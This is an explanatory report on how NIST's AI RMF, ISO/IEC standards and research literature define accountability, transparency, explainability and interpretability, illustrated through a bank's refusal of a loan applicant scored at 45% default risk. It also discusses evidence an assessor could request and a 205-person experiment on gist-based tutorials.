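# Accountability, transparency, explainability and interpretability in AI risk frameworks: what each requires and how to check it

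## What the four properties mean, shown on one refused loan

A risk framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published method for identifying, measuring and handling the risks of an organisation's AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, lists safety, security, privacy and fairness among the properties of a trustworthy system. It also lists four properties that concern what people can know about a system and who has to answer for it: accountability, transparency, explainability and interpretability.

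A system is transparent when appropriate information about it and its outputs reaches the people who need it. It is explainable when someone can describe the mechanism that produced an output, and interpretable when a person can tell what the output means for the purpose at hand. Accountability means that a named person or organisation must answer for the system's outcomes and can face consequences for them.

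Specialists often blur the distinctions between these words. For example, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM's research division, uses "explainable" and "interpretable" more or less as synonyms. This is a problem for anyone who has to show that a system has the four properties, or judge whether it does, because evidence for one may not establish the others.

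### One loan, four questions

A bank uses a computer model to score loan applications. The model estimates that one applicant has a 45% chance of defaulting, or failing to repay. The bank refuses anyone above 30%, so it refuses her.

The refusal resulted from both the 45%, which the model produced, and the 30%, which people at the bank chose. A complaint about the decision could concern either.

A regulator looking into the case asks what system the bank used, and on what data. This is a question about transparency, which the bank can answer with facts and documents showing the model and its version, who built it, which past loans were used to build it, and what information the bank gave it about this applicant.

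The bank's engineer wants to know how the model got from the application to 45%, which calls for explainability. A good answer describes that process in enough detail for the engineer to find and fix a fault.

Interpretability concerns whether the loan officer can understand what 45% means for this decision, including whether it is high, what to compare it with, and whether it leaves room for judgement. A description of the model's inner workings may not help with this.

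The applicant asks who is responsible if the 45% is wrong. Only accountability helps her here, because it requires a person or office to have the duty to review the result and the power to change it.

NIST pairs transparency with "what", explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why". The distinction between "how" and "why" is the hardest to see, and it comes from experimental psychology. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), which NIST published before its framework, illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation for the light is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic.

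He also works through a refusal like the bank's, in which an algorithm recommends turning down a rental applicant. To explain the result, an analyst would put the applicant's details into the algorithm's formula, calculate her probability of success and observe that it falls below the cut-off. To interpret it, a person would say that she looks like a risk because she has no rental history, and that she should build one up. The applicant can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about AI, but it would be of little use to an engineer debugging the system.

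In practice, people ask more than one question each. Arya and colleagues use a loan model as an example and describe five people who want different things from it, so one document is unlikely to serve them all. The loan officer wants to check whether a recommendation is justified, perhaps by looking at similar past applicants. The refused applicant wants to know a few factors she could change before applying again. A bank executive cares little about any single case and wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors, while a regulator wants to know whether the model's behaviour as a whole complies with the law. The developer wants to know where the model is more and less confident in order to improve it.

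### Where the 45% comes from

No programmer at the bank wrote a rule that turns this applicant's details into 45%. The bank used machine learning, a way of making software in which a computer derives the rule from examples. Broniatowski sets out the steps in a diagram. Engineers begin with a family of formulas, such as

y = f(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)

Here each x is a fact about the case, such as income or existing debt, and each a is a blank for a number that sets how much that fact counts. In training, the computer fills in the blanks by adjusting the numbers until the formula's outputs match the known outcomes in past records as closely as it can. In Broniatowski's diagram, a₁ becomes 5 and aₙ becomes 9. These numbers are the model's parameters, which people who work with neural networks usually call weights. The formula with its parameters filled in is the machine learning model. Given a new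 case, it produces an output (6.1342% in the diagram), which a person reads and uses to decide what to do.

It matters that the diagram includes the person, because a loan decision can go wrong when somebody misunderstands a sound number. It can also go wrong because the past records were poor, the formula suited the problem badly, or the applicant's details contained a mistake.

A patient reader can follow a formula with a dozen parameters. A deep neural network is harder to follow because it consists of many layers of small formulas, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and can have millions or billions of parameters. A single parameter need not correspond to anything a banker would recognise. Broniatowski notes that people cannot analyse such networks as easily as the simple formula in his rental example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,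 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces the difficulty to training, in which people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a deep neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A bank might use one to summarise an application or draft the refusal letter. The bank's scoring model could be a short formula or a deep network, and what the engineer can tell anyone depends largely on which the bank uses.

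### A published model that nobody can follow

Suppose the bank scores applicants with a very large neural network and publishes everything about it. Some developers do this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss language model whose developers released the weights and the code for training and testing, and all its training datasets are public.

Such openness is uncommon. *Open weights* means that anyone can obtain a model's parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses *open source* to mean the release of the whole production process, including source code and training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 selected language model releases, classifies 27 as open-weights, with limited access to the other materials, and 14 as releases that outsiders could in principle reproduce. A bank that calls its model "open" may therefore not have answered the regulator's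 question about data.

If the bank held nothing back, the applicant could, with a powerful enough computer, run the model on her own application and get exactly 45% herself. That would confirm the bank's arithmetic, but neither she nor the bank could explain how her income, her debts and the rest of her file combined to give that figure. The system would be about as transparent as a system can be, but it would not be explainable. Barez and colleagues say more generally that we do not understand how neural networks work.

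"Nobody can follow" needs a qualification in 2026, because AI models have begun to read the parameters of other models. Takehi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play from its weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) followed up on this result by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. The model recovered some real structure. Identifying what a small network does is still far from tracing how a large one arrived at 45% for a particular person.

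### A clear mechanism and a misread number

Now suppose the bank's model is a formula that fits on one page. The engineer takes the loan officer through it line by line, and the officer follows every step. The officer then sees that the result, 45%, is less than half, concludes that the applicant will probably repay, and asks to have the refusal reversed.

The officer is right that the applicant will probably repay, but wrong to use "more likely than not" as the test. If the model's probabilities are sound, about 55 of every 100 applicants with her score will repay. Suppose the bank earns $3,000 on each repaid loan and loses $7,000 on each default. At a 30% chance of default, the expected gain (0.70 × $3,000) and the expected loss (0.30 × $7,000) are both $2,100, which is why the bank set its cutoff there. At 45%, the expected gain falls to $1,650 and the expected loss rises to $3,150, so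 the bank would lose an average of $1,500 per loan. The formula doesn't show any of this, because it depends on what the bank uses the probability for.

An officer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat 45% as a finding that this applicant is a bad payer, when she may well be one of the 55 in 100 who are not.

Broniatowski gives an example of the same problem among people who work with models professionally. Four programs sort online behaviour into malicious and harmless. One is accurate 26.7% of the time and another 52.4%. A novice prefers the second, although it is barely better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time if the two categories were equally common. A computer scientist would see that reversing every answer from the first program would make it right 73.3% of the time. The novice could have a complete description of both programs and still choose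 badly. Broniatowski thinks detailed accounts of a mechanism are likely to confuse users without technical training, and that a simple description in familiar terms would serve them better.

### A good explanation and nobody to appeal to

In the last case, the bank does well on everything except accountability. In its letter, the bank tells the applicant which model it used, gives the 45% and the 30%, and explains how they relate. It also tells her that two missed payments on a credit card counted most against her, but she has never held that card.

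The letter accurately describes what went into the score, so she knows exactly what is wrong. She calls the branch, but the officer has no authority to change a score. The firm that supplied the model deals only with the bank. The agency that keeps her credit file offers to look into the entry but cannot change the loan decision. Although each can explain its own part, none has a duty to correct the decision.

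Similar things have happened to real applicants. Broniatowski cites "Locked Out", a series of news reports about loan and rental applications that failed because of badly recorded or handled data, and about the trouble people had getting the errors corrected.

Errors in the data are also easier to appeal than errors in the model's logic. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguished between the two in an online experiment on explanations, which used consumer credit as its test case. If the credit card is the problem, correcting one entry in the applicant's file may be enough. But if the model wrongly treats a recent change of address as a sign of default, her file is already accurate, and she needs to reach someone with authority over the model.

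Even a willing bank may be unable to correct a mistaken refusal. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes in its White Paper 116 that an opaque scoring system limits the lender as well as the applicant, because the lender cannot easily identify, correct or override a wrong score. Accountability therefore depends on the other properties, although they are not enough to ensure it.

### Frameworks, standards and laws

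NIST's framework is voluntary, so a bank can ignore it without breaking any rule. It is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, classes it as non-binding in its policy catalogue entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). NIST is also revising the 2023 text, in part because the White House directed it, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

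A standard is usually narrower and more exact. It comes from a standards body, whose members agree on common definitions, requirements and tests and publish them for others to use. Two such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), issue joint documents on AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework on the four properties, takes its definition of reliability from an ISO/IEC text. Standards are voluntary too, unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory.

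In the United States, a bank must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, whether or not the bank has adopted an AI risk framework. They require a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored.

Supervisors' guidance falls somewhere between a framework and a law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, wrote a framework for its examiners in November 2026. OCC (2026) covers credit decisions among many other uses of AI, and directs examiners to consider who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. It applies mainly to systems that generate content or act on their own. A plain scoring model like the one in the example comes under the agency's separate principles for managing model risk. The document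 uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI", following an executive order replacing the older term, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September.

Meeting one of these kinds of obligation does not satisfy the others. The developers of Apertus publish a document on transparency and copyright under a European code of practice, but they state that they do so voluntarily and do not assert that it satisfies any obligation. The bank should be as careful, because it could follow every suggestion in NIST's framework, publish a thorough description of its model, and still break Regulation B by giving this applicant the wrong reasons in its letter.

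## Reading what NIST asks for under each property

NIST's framework covers the four properties in two short sections, 3.4 ("Accountable and Transparent") and 3.5 ("Explainable and Interpretable"). Both consist of definitions and general advice, with no checklist, so a bank that adopts the framework and anyone assessing the bank have to work out what would count as following the advice.

Explainability and interpretability concern the system and its output, while accountability and transparency also concern the organisation around it. NIST's diagram shows accountability and transparency as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because they apply to all of them. In the loan case, an explanation of the 45% can cover only the model, but a transparent account also has to cover the people who chose the 30% cut-off.

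### Accountable and transparent

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. The definition covers the loan applicant even if nobody told her the model existed and she believes an officer read her file.

The information covers the training data, the model's structure and intended uses, and who made the deployment decisions and when. NIST expects the bank to give people what suits their role and knowledge, rather than giving everyone all of it. The bank may also take into account the cost of providing the information and the need to protect proprietary information. Because a bank could disclose very little and call it appropriate, an assessor should ask it to write down what each group receives and what that group is supposed to be able to do with it.

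Section 3.4 does not define accountability. It says that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, that the relationship between accountability and risk varies between cultures, legal systems and sectors, and that developers and deployers should consider doing more when life or liberty is at stake. None of this requires a bank to name someone who must answer to the applicant.

NIST says that "accountability presupposes transparency", which is too strong if taken literally. A court could compare the bank's refusals with the applicants' true credit records and order it to compensate people it had wrongly refused, while learning almost nothing about the model. Later in the section, NIST more cautiously calls transparency "often necessary" for redress. That is easier to defend, because holding the bank to account for a refusal usually requires knowing that a model contributed to it, what the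 model produced and who decided to rely on it. An assessor who finds that the bank has no records of this has good reason to doubt that anyone can hold it to account. If the records exist, the assessor still needs to find out who must act on them.

NIST says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that these faults are harder to rule out in an opaque system, especially as it changes over time.

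### Explainable and interpretable

In section 3.5, NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the purpose it was designed for.

The bank can keep a representation of a mechanism in a file, but not the meaning of an output, which depends on a purpose and on a person who knows that purpose. A 45% chance of default is high for the bank, which wants to lend at a profit, but a charity deciding who should receive debt advice might see it as a reason to say yes.

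To manage a lack of explainability, NIST recommends describing how the system works in terms suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill. It expects this to make the system easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. For interpretability, it advises telling people why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation.

To explain its model, the bank needs both a general description of how it works and a way to trace individual cases, in addition to a reason for each refusal. NIST sums up the three properties as "what", "how" and "why", and describes explainability as answering how *a decision* was made. A general description of the model would not tell the engineer how this applicant's details became 45%.

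### The trade-offs NIST admits

NIST acknowledges that these properties can conflict with others on its list. For example, making a system more interpretable may reduce privacy. The loan officer would understand the 45% figure better after seeing how similar past applicants fared, but those applicants' finances are confidential, and if only a handful resemble the current applicant, removing their names may not conceal their identities.

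Interpretability may also conflict with predictive accuracy. Suppose a neural network would avoid ten more defaults a year than a one-page formula, while approving just as many people who repay. At $7,000 per default, the network would save the bank $70,000 a year, but the bank would give up a formula its officers can follow. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off and its size, but that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that the organisation should make it transparently and be able to justify it.

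NIST sets no minimum for any property here, so the evidence has to be a record of the bank's choice of model. It should show which models the bank compared, how they performed on the same applicants, and who chose between them. If the bank never built the simpler model, it has no grounds for saying that accuracy required the complicated one.

Doing well on one property does not make up for failing on another. NIST's examples of undesirable systems include one that is accurate but opaque, and one that is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate.

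### What the bank could show

The second part of the framework, the Core, covers how to put these ideas into practice. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the Core's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST divides into categories and subcategories. Subcategory MEASURE 2.8 covers accountability and transparency, and MEASURE 2.9 covers explainability and interpretability. NIST's companion Playbook, first released in complete form on 30 March 2023, has an entry for each. Anyone formally auditing a system against the framework should work from the text of those entries.

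The definitions in sections 3.4 and 3.5 imply much about what would count as evidence. The table applies them to the loan. Its examples are suggestions for this case, since NIST prescribes no particular documents in either section.

| Property | What the definition implies | What the bank could show | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone answers for outcomes | The office responsible for the model and the 30% cut-off, with a disputed refusal that it reopened | An ethics policy that names nobody |
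| Transparency | Suitable information reaches each group | Dated records of the data, model version and cut-off; the notice applicants receive; a log of warnings to staff about faults | A thorough technical report that applicants never see |
| Explainability | Someone can describe the mechanism | An engineer using the documentation to trace one score and find a deliberate fault | A diagram that nobody has checked against the model |
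| Interpretability | People can tell what the output means for its purpose | Loan officers' answers to test cases on either side of the cut-off | Signatures showing that officers attended training |

An assessor will learn more about explainability and interpretability by setting people a task than by reading documents. To test explainability, the assessor could swap two columns, such as income and existing debt, in a copy of the system and ask an engineer to find out why the scores have changed. Reproducing the 45% is a weaker test because it requires no understanding.

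### The theory behind the split

Broniatowski based his distinction between explainability and interpretability on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people understand information. According to the theory, a person who sees a number stores two versions of it at the same time. The *verbatim* version is the exact figure, and the *gist* is its simple meaning in context. A loan officer who sees an applicant's score might store both "45%" and "too risky for us".

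According to Broniatowski, the theory also predicts that people prefer the least precise version that still separates their options. They start with a contrast such as "some risk" against "no risk", move on to "more" or "less" if that doesn't help, and then to exact numbers. Software, by contrast, works only with exact values.

Broniatowski places explanations closer to the verbatim side and interpretations on the gist side. The gist of a "check engine" light, for example, is "take it to a mechanic."

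In a medical example, a model estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. To explain this, the system would list the weight it gives to each symptom, multiply each weight by the patient's value for that symptom, and add up the results. The interpretation for the doctor would be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people if doctors use them needlessly. This interpretation depends on value judgments that aren't in the formula. A doctor might reasonably reject the recommendation, for instance if the patient is unusually prone to bacterial infections.

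Broniatowski's definition of interpretation refers to the goals, values and preferences of end users as well as the system's purpose. NIST's 2023 definition keeps only the purpose, although the end of the section mentions the output's meaning to the user. To the bank, 45% means "refuse", but to the applicant it could mean that she will probably repay and should try a lender with a higher cut-off. A bank could meet the 2023 definition without considering what the number means to her.

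### Two other NIST accounts from the same year

NIST published a different treatment five months after Broniatowski's report, with Broniatowski among its authors. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should follow four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality.
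- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The second principle makes comprehension part of explainability, whereas Broniatowski treats meaning as part of interpretability. If the bank has an accurate technical account of its model that no loan officer can understand, the model is explainable under the 2023 definition, but the account does not meet Phillips and colleagues' standard for the officers. Section 3.5 refers readers to both publications without mentioning this difference.

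The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The bank might correctly explain how the model reached 45% for someone who would have repaid, or give false reasons for refusing someone who would have defaulted. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had standard measures for the accuracy of decisions but were still developing them for explanations. They also saw a tension between making explanations accurate and making them meaningful, since a complete account can overwhelm its audience and a simple one leaves things out. They compared this to a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a parent.

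Sections 3.4 and 3.5 have no direct equivalent of knowledge limits. The paper gives the example of a bird-identification program that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. The bank's model might face the same problem with an applicant who has just arrived from abroad, if all its training records came from people with local credit histories. It should then decline to give a score. Even the best explanation of the 45% would not reveal that the model had no basis for the number.

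NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a preparatory draft for the framework, appeared a month later. It defined explainability as the user's *perception* of how a model works, such as what output to expect from a given input. The final 2023 framework defines it as a representation of the mechanism, which changes the evidence a bank would need. Under the draft, an assessor would ask users to predict the model's outputs, whereas under the final text the bank can begin with a document describing the mechanism.

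In the draft, NIST also gave a different cause of risk for each property: too little information for transparency, too little technical knowledge for explainability, and difficulty making sense of the output for interpretability. In the final version, NIST attributes both explainability and interpretability risks to difficulty making sense of the output, which makes the two properties less distinct than they were in the draft.

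Accountability lost the most content between the two texts. The draft linked it to blame and to the party responsible if a risk materializes. NIST left this out of section 3.4, although it is close to what the refused applicant needs.

### An experiment with 205 people

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people make better judgements when someone tells them what a system's numbers mean. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (2024) describes a test of that prediction. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in July and August 2021. Of the 240 who completed the survey, they excluded 35 for failing attention checks or not completing the tutorial.

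The participants used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how a web link spreads on social media. Each had to judge whether one of three links was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. The tool's figures clearly indicated a campaign for one link, clearly indicated no campaign for another, and were mixed for the third. All three links led to articles containing misinformation about COVID-19, so participants could not answer just by spotting a false story.

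Everyone received a verbatim tutorial on how the tool calculates its figures, such as the number of platforms a link has spread to. A randomly chosen group then read a second tutorial, "The Bottom Line", which gave the gist. For instance, it explained that a high platform score might indicate a campaign, because a link on more platforms reaches more people who could be manipulated. It also explained that most links score 1 or lower.

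The gist tutorial widened the gap between people's ratings of the uncoordinated link and of the other two (F(2,199) = 3.74, p = 0.03), but it did not make people more suspicious in general (F(1,199) = 0.35, p = 0.55). The effect on the gap was small. Its partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside, was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the choice of link. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for whether people had reported the tool's figures correctly. This supports the theory's main point, that someone can read a number accurately and miss what it means.

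People who had read the gist tutorial were more likely than the others to call the mixed link part of a campaign. The researchers regard this as consistent with the theory, since people sort cases into "some" and "none". But an applicant with a 10% chance of default and one with a 45% chance both present *some* risk, and a bank wants to lend only to the first. Any gist the bank teaches its loan officers has to be about the 30% cut-off.

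The researchers also asked participants to rate the tool's interpretability and explainability on separate six-item scales. The interpretability scale included "The system's results make sense to me", and the explainability scale included "I can explain how the system generated its output". Both scales were internally consistent, with Cronbach's alphas of 0.91 and 0.89 (alpha measures how well the items on a scale agree, and its maximum is 1). Scores on the two scales were correlated, but interpretability ratings rose with mathematical skill and confidence in mathematics, while explainability ratings were not significantly associated with either.

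People who rated the tool as more interpretable also distinguished better between the links. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing their other results, and found much the same for a third scale, on whether the tool gave people new insights. They don't report the result for explainability in the main text. The experiment offers some evidence that people distinguish between the two properties, but it doesn't establish that interpretability helps them judge the links and explainability does not.

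Several features of the design limit what a bank can take from it:

- The gist group received extra guidance. The verbatim tutorial contained no advice on how to reach a judgement, so the benefit may have come from having any advice at all. The researchers could not measure how long people spent reading.
- The "correct" answers came from the tool's own figures. The experiment measured whether people read those figures as the designers intended, and had no independent evidence of who was behind each link.
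- Participants rated their own understanding. Those who reported more data science experience tended to score lower on mathematical ability but rate their own ability higher, and they also found the tool more useful. A loan officer's assurance that 45% makes sense is weak evidence that it does.
- The sample consisted of online workers, 81% of them white and 76% with at least a four-year degree. Each judged one link, which leaves about 34 people for each combination of link and tutorial. The researchers suggest repeating the study with professionals.

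### Two meanings of "why"

NIST assigns "why" to interpretability but uses the word in more than one sense. "Why did the model give her 45%?" can be a question about mechanism, with an answer about inputs and weights, or about meaning, with an answer about what makes her a poor risk for this lender. NIST's definition of interpretability covers only meaning. But NIST also advises describing why the system made a particular prediction, and you can't do that honestly without saying something about what produced the prediction.

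Broniatowski's report has the same difficulty separating "how" from "why". In an example about sorting job applicants, he refers to the explanation for "why" the software made a decision, then treats this as a question of "how" in the next sentence. In the rental example, he notes that an analyst with the formula might find that rental history contributed most to the result, but rental history is also central to his interpretation. The same fact can appear in both an explanation and an interpretation, with more detail in the first and more context in the second.

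This causes trouble when a reason is meaningful but false. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. She understands this reason and it fits the purpose of lending, but the model gave most weight to two missed credit card payments. NIST's definition of interpretability allows the false reason because it does not require the meaning to match the mechanism. The principle of explanation accuracy does rule it out, and an assessor should apply that principle to interpretations too. ISO and IEC have separate terms for a reason that affected a decision and one that would merely have been enough for it.

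The split is still useful because the engineer needs more detail than the loan officer can use. But anyone writing a requirement or a test should replace "why" with a more specific question, such as "What in the model and her data produced 45%?" or "What does 45% mean for this loan?" These questions are harder to confuse with each other, and the bank should check that its answers to them agree.

### Where the framework stands

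NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023. It states on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that a revision is under way, but no revised version had appeared by early December 2026. Sections 3.4 and 3.5 mention none of the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove in July 2025, so those deletions alone would not change the four properties, although NIST may also make other changes. A bank should cite version 1.0 and record the date it used that version.

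NIST has also been adding supplements called profiles. Its July 2024 profile on generative AI would be relevant if the bank used a language model to draft its refusal letters. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

Federal vocabulary has changed faster than the framework. Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal usage. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the change applies to new official documents, while existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. For the order's purposes, the new term includes everything that federal law already defines as AI, such as machine-based systems that make predictions towards goals set by people. A one-page scoring formula can therefore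 count as "super intelligence" under the order, although elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than any human.

The legal definition may also change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition.

NIST has started to use the term "super intelligence" (SI). Its general AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, though it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as an area of technology risk. Wiley warns that federal terminology may diverge from the terms used in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Anyone looking for the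 revised framework should search for both terms, and a bank whose policies refer to "AI systems" should state in them that these include what federal agencies call SI.

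## Translating between NIST, ISO/IEC, OECD and research usage

Suppose the bank buys its scoring model from an outside firm, and the contract says "The system shall be interpretable." If NIST's definition applies, the supplier has to show that loan officers can tell what a score of 45% means for a lending decision. A machine learning researcher who wrote the same sentence might have wanted a formula short enough to read, and someone who studies the insides of neural networks might have wanted an account of the computation that produced the score. Evidence that the system meets one of these requirements would not establish that it meets the others.

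Broniatowski compares explainability and interpretability with flexibility, survivability and the other "ilities" that engineers want from complex systems. People have long used the same "ility" to mean different things, and have also used different ones interchangeably. A bank that answers to more than one authority is likely to run into both problems.

### Finding out which meaning applies

The bank should first find the definition, which may be in the contract or regulation itself or in a standard that the contract cites. If it is in a standard, the edition matters. ISO/IEC 22989, the main international vocabulary for AI, dates from 2022, but the catalogue entry from Slovenia's standards body (SIST, 2026) refers to a corrected version of December 2025. A European amendment on generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025) has a listed publication date of March 2027. If there is no definition, the bank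 should propose one in writing and get the other side to agree to it before building or testing begins.

The next step is to identify the audience, because a definition that mentions understanding is incomplete until it specifies who has to understand. The supplier's engineers, the loan officers and the refused applicant would each need a different test.

The next step is to ask whether the requirement concerns the model, the output or the organisation. The length of a formula concerns the model, an officer's understanding of the 45% figure concerns the output, and an office's power to reopen a refusal concerns the organisation. The term "explainability" can itself refer to different objects. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide to generative AI, separates model, process and data explainability.

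The bank also has to decide what the system includes. If the supplier's software only calculates a score, an explanation of its output has to account for the 45%. If the software also applies the 30% cut-off, its output is the refusal, and the explanation has to cover the cut-off too.

### ISO/IEC's umbrella term

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification published in September 2025, uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for methods that people also discuss under the names "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency". It defines a system as explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The term does not cover transparency itself, which ISO/IEC (2025) addresses in a separate standard, 12792, and the engineering association IEEE addresses in its standard 7001.

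TS 6254 has "interpretability" in its title, but none of its 30 definitions covers that word on its own. The closest is *intrinsic interpretability*, which describes a model whose structure or content sets out its decision process intelligibly. If a contract uses the phrase "interpretable as defined in TS 6254", the supplier has to guess whether the bank wants a model people can read or reasons they can understand.

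ISO/IEC separates *explanation* from *interpretation*. An explanation is a reason expressed in a way that people can understand, and an interpretation is a person's understanding of that reason. If the bank writes to the applicant that two missed credit card payments raised her score, the letter is an explanation, and her understanding of it is an interpretation. An engineer who reads a one-page formula and sees how missed payments affect the score has an interpretation without having been given an explanation.

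A copy of the letter is evidence that the bank expressed a reason. To show that applicants understand the reason, the bank would have to ask some of them.

NIST distinguishes a system's mechanism from the meaning of its output, while ISO/IEC distinguishes expressing a reason from understanding it. An applicant who can correctly say that missed payments raised her score has an interpretation in ISO/IEC's sense, even if she doesn't know whether a score of 45% is high.

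Like Arya and colleagues, ISO/IEC distinguishes what a developer needs from what a loan applicant needs. It accepts that an explanation for the applicant may prioritize what she can understand and control over faithfulness to how the system works. Suppose her short credit history added 12 percentage points to her score and her debts added 5. The bank could tell her only about the debts, which she can pay down. That explanation would be true and useful, but she might think the debts were the main reason. In the United States, it might also breach Regulation B's rule on principal reasons.

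### Rationale and justification

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a *rationale* for a decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A *justification* is information that would be sufficient for making the decision, whether or not it affected that process.

Suppose the bank's lending policy allows staff to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of their annual income, as this applicant's do. Her debts are then a justification for refusing her. But the model does not use her debts. Her missed payments brought her score to 45%, so they are the rationale.

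An engineer can check this by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. If removing the missed payments lowers the score from 45% to 24%, the missed payments affected the result. If halving her debts leaves the score at 45%, there is no sign that the debts affected it. One unchanged score is weak evidence, though, because a model may respond only to a larger change or to two changes together. The engineer should try several changes and check whether the model receives the debts as an input.

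A justification can be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the refusal was acceptable under the bank's policy, but not for someone looking for a fault. If the model had reached 45% because of the applicant's postcode, her debts would justify the refusal just as well, and a letter citing them would hide the problem.

ISO/IEC counts both rationales and justifications as "reasons", so a system can meet its definition of explainability by giving only justifications. But one of its listed objectives for explainability is to ensure that a decision was made for the right reasons, which requires a rationale. A buyer who wants to know what produced a score should write "rationale" into the contract.

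The specification also defines *behavioural accuracy*, which is how closely the results people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This measure cannot distinguish a rationale from a justification either. If most people with high debts have also missed payments, the rule "refuse anyone with high debts" might predict 95 of the model's last 100 decisions, even though the model never uses debts.

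A supplier asked for a rationale may be unable to give one. Babic and Cohen (2024), two legal scholars who oppose a general requirement of explainability, argue that the prevailing methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision. If they are right about the method a supplier uses, its rationale may justify the decision without giving the actual reasons for it. The buyer should ask how the supplier established that the stated causes affected the decision.

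### Two kinds of black box

"Black box" has two meanings in ISO/IEC's specification, each with a clearer name. A *closed box* lets a user's software obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability, so people cannot follow its decision process from its structure or content. ISO/IEC notes that access alone does not make a model intelligible, and that a structure of millions of parameters is usually not intelligible.

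The bank's model could be closed without being opaque, or the reverse. If the supplier keeps a one-page formula on its own servers and returns only scores, the model is a closed box to the bank, although anyone who saw the formula could follow it. A very large neural network with published parameters is open but opaque.

The remedies also differ. The bank can open a closed box by negotiating the right to inspect the model. If the model is opaque, more access will not help, so the bank has to choose a simpler model or use methods that analyse a model after training. A policy that bans "black boxes" should specify which kind it means, or a supplier could comply by giving the bank access to a model that nobody can understand.

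### The older ISO/IEC definitions

TS 6254 builds on the general vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022). As quoted by Holistic AI, an AI governance company, that standard defines explainability as the property of a system to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people can understand. The standard has subclauses on explainability and transparency but none on interpretability.

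The 2025 definition is stricter about the audience because the bank has to say who should understand the explanation. It is looser about the reasons because it also admits justifications, while the earlier definition admits only factors "influencing" a result, which must have had some effect on it. A bank that moves from one standard to the other could lose one of these safeguards without noticing.

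ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, adopts the older ISO definition and describes explainability as answering "why" the system made a decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. NIST uses "why" for interpretability, so someone who matched the two documents' terms by that word would wrongly equate ITI's explainability with NIST's interpretability.

ISO/IEC's definition of transparency changed less, with one verb replaced. In the 2022 standard, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it "is made available" to the relevant stakeholders. In TS 6254, the information "is communicated" to them. A description of the model on the bank's website is available to the applicant even if she doesn't know it exists. To show that it communicated the information, the bank would need something like a record that it sent her the description.

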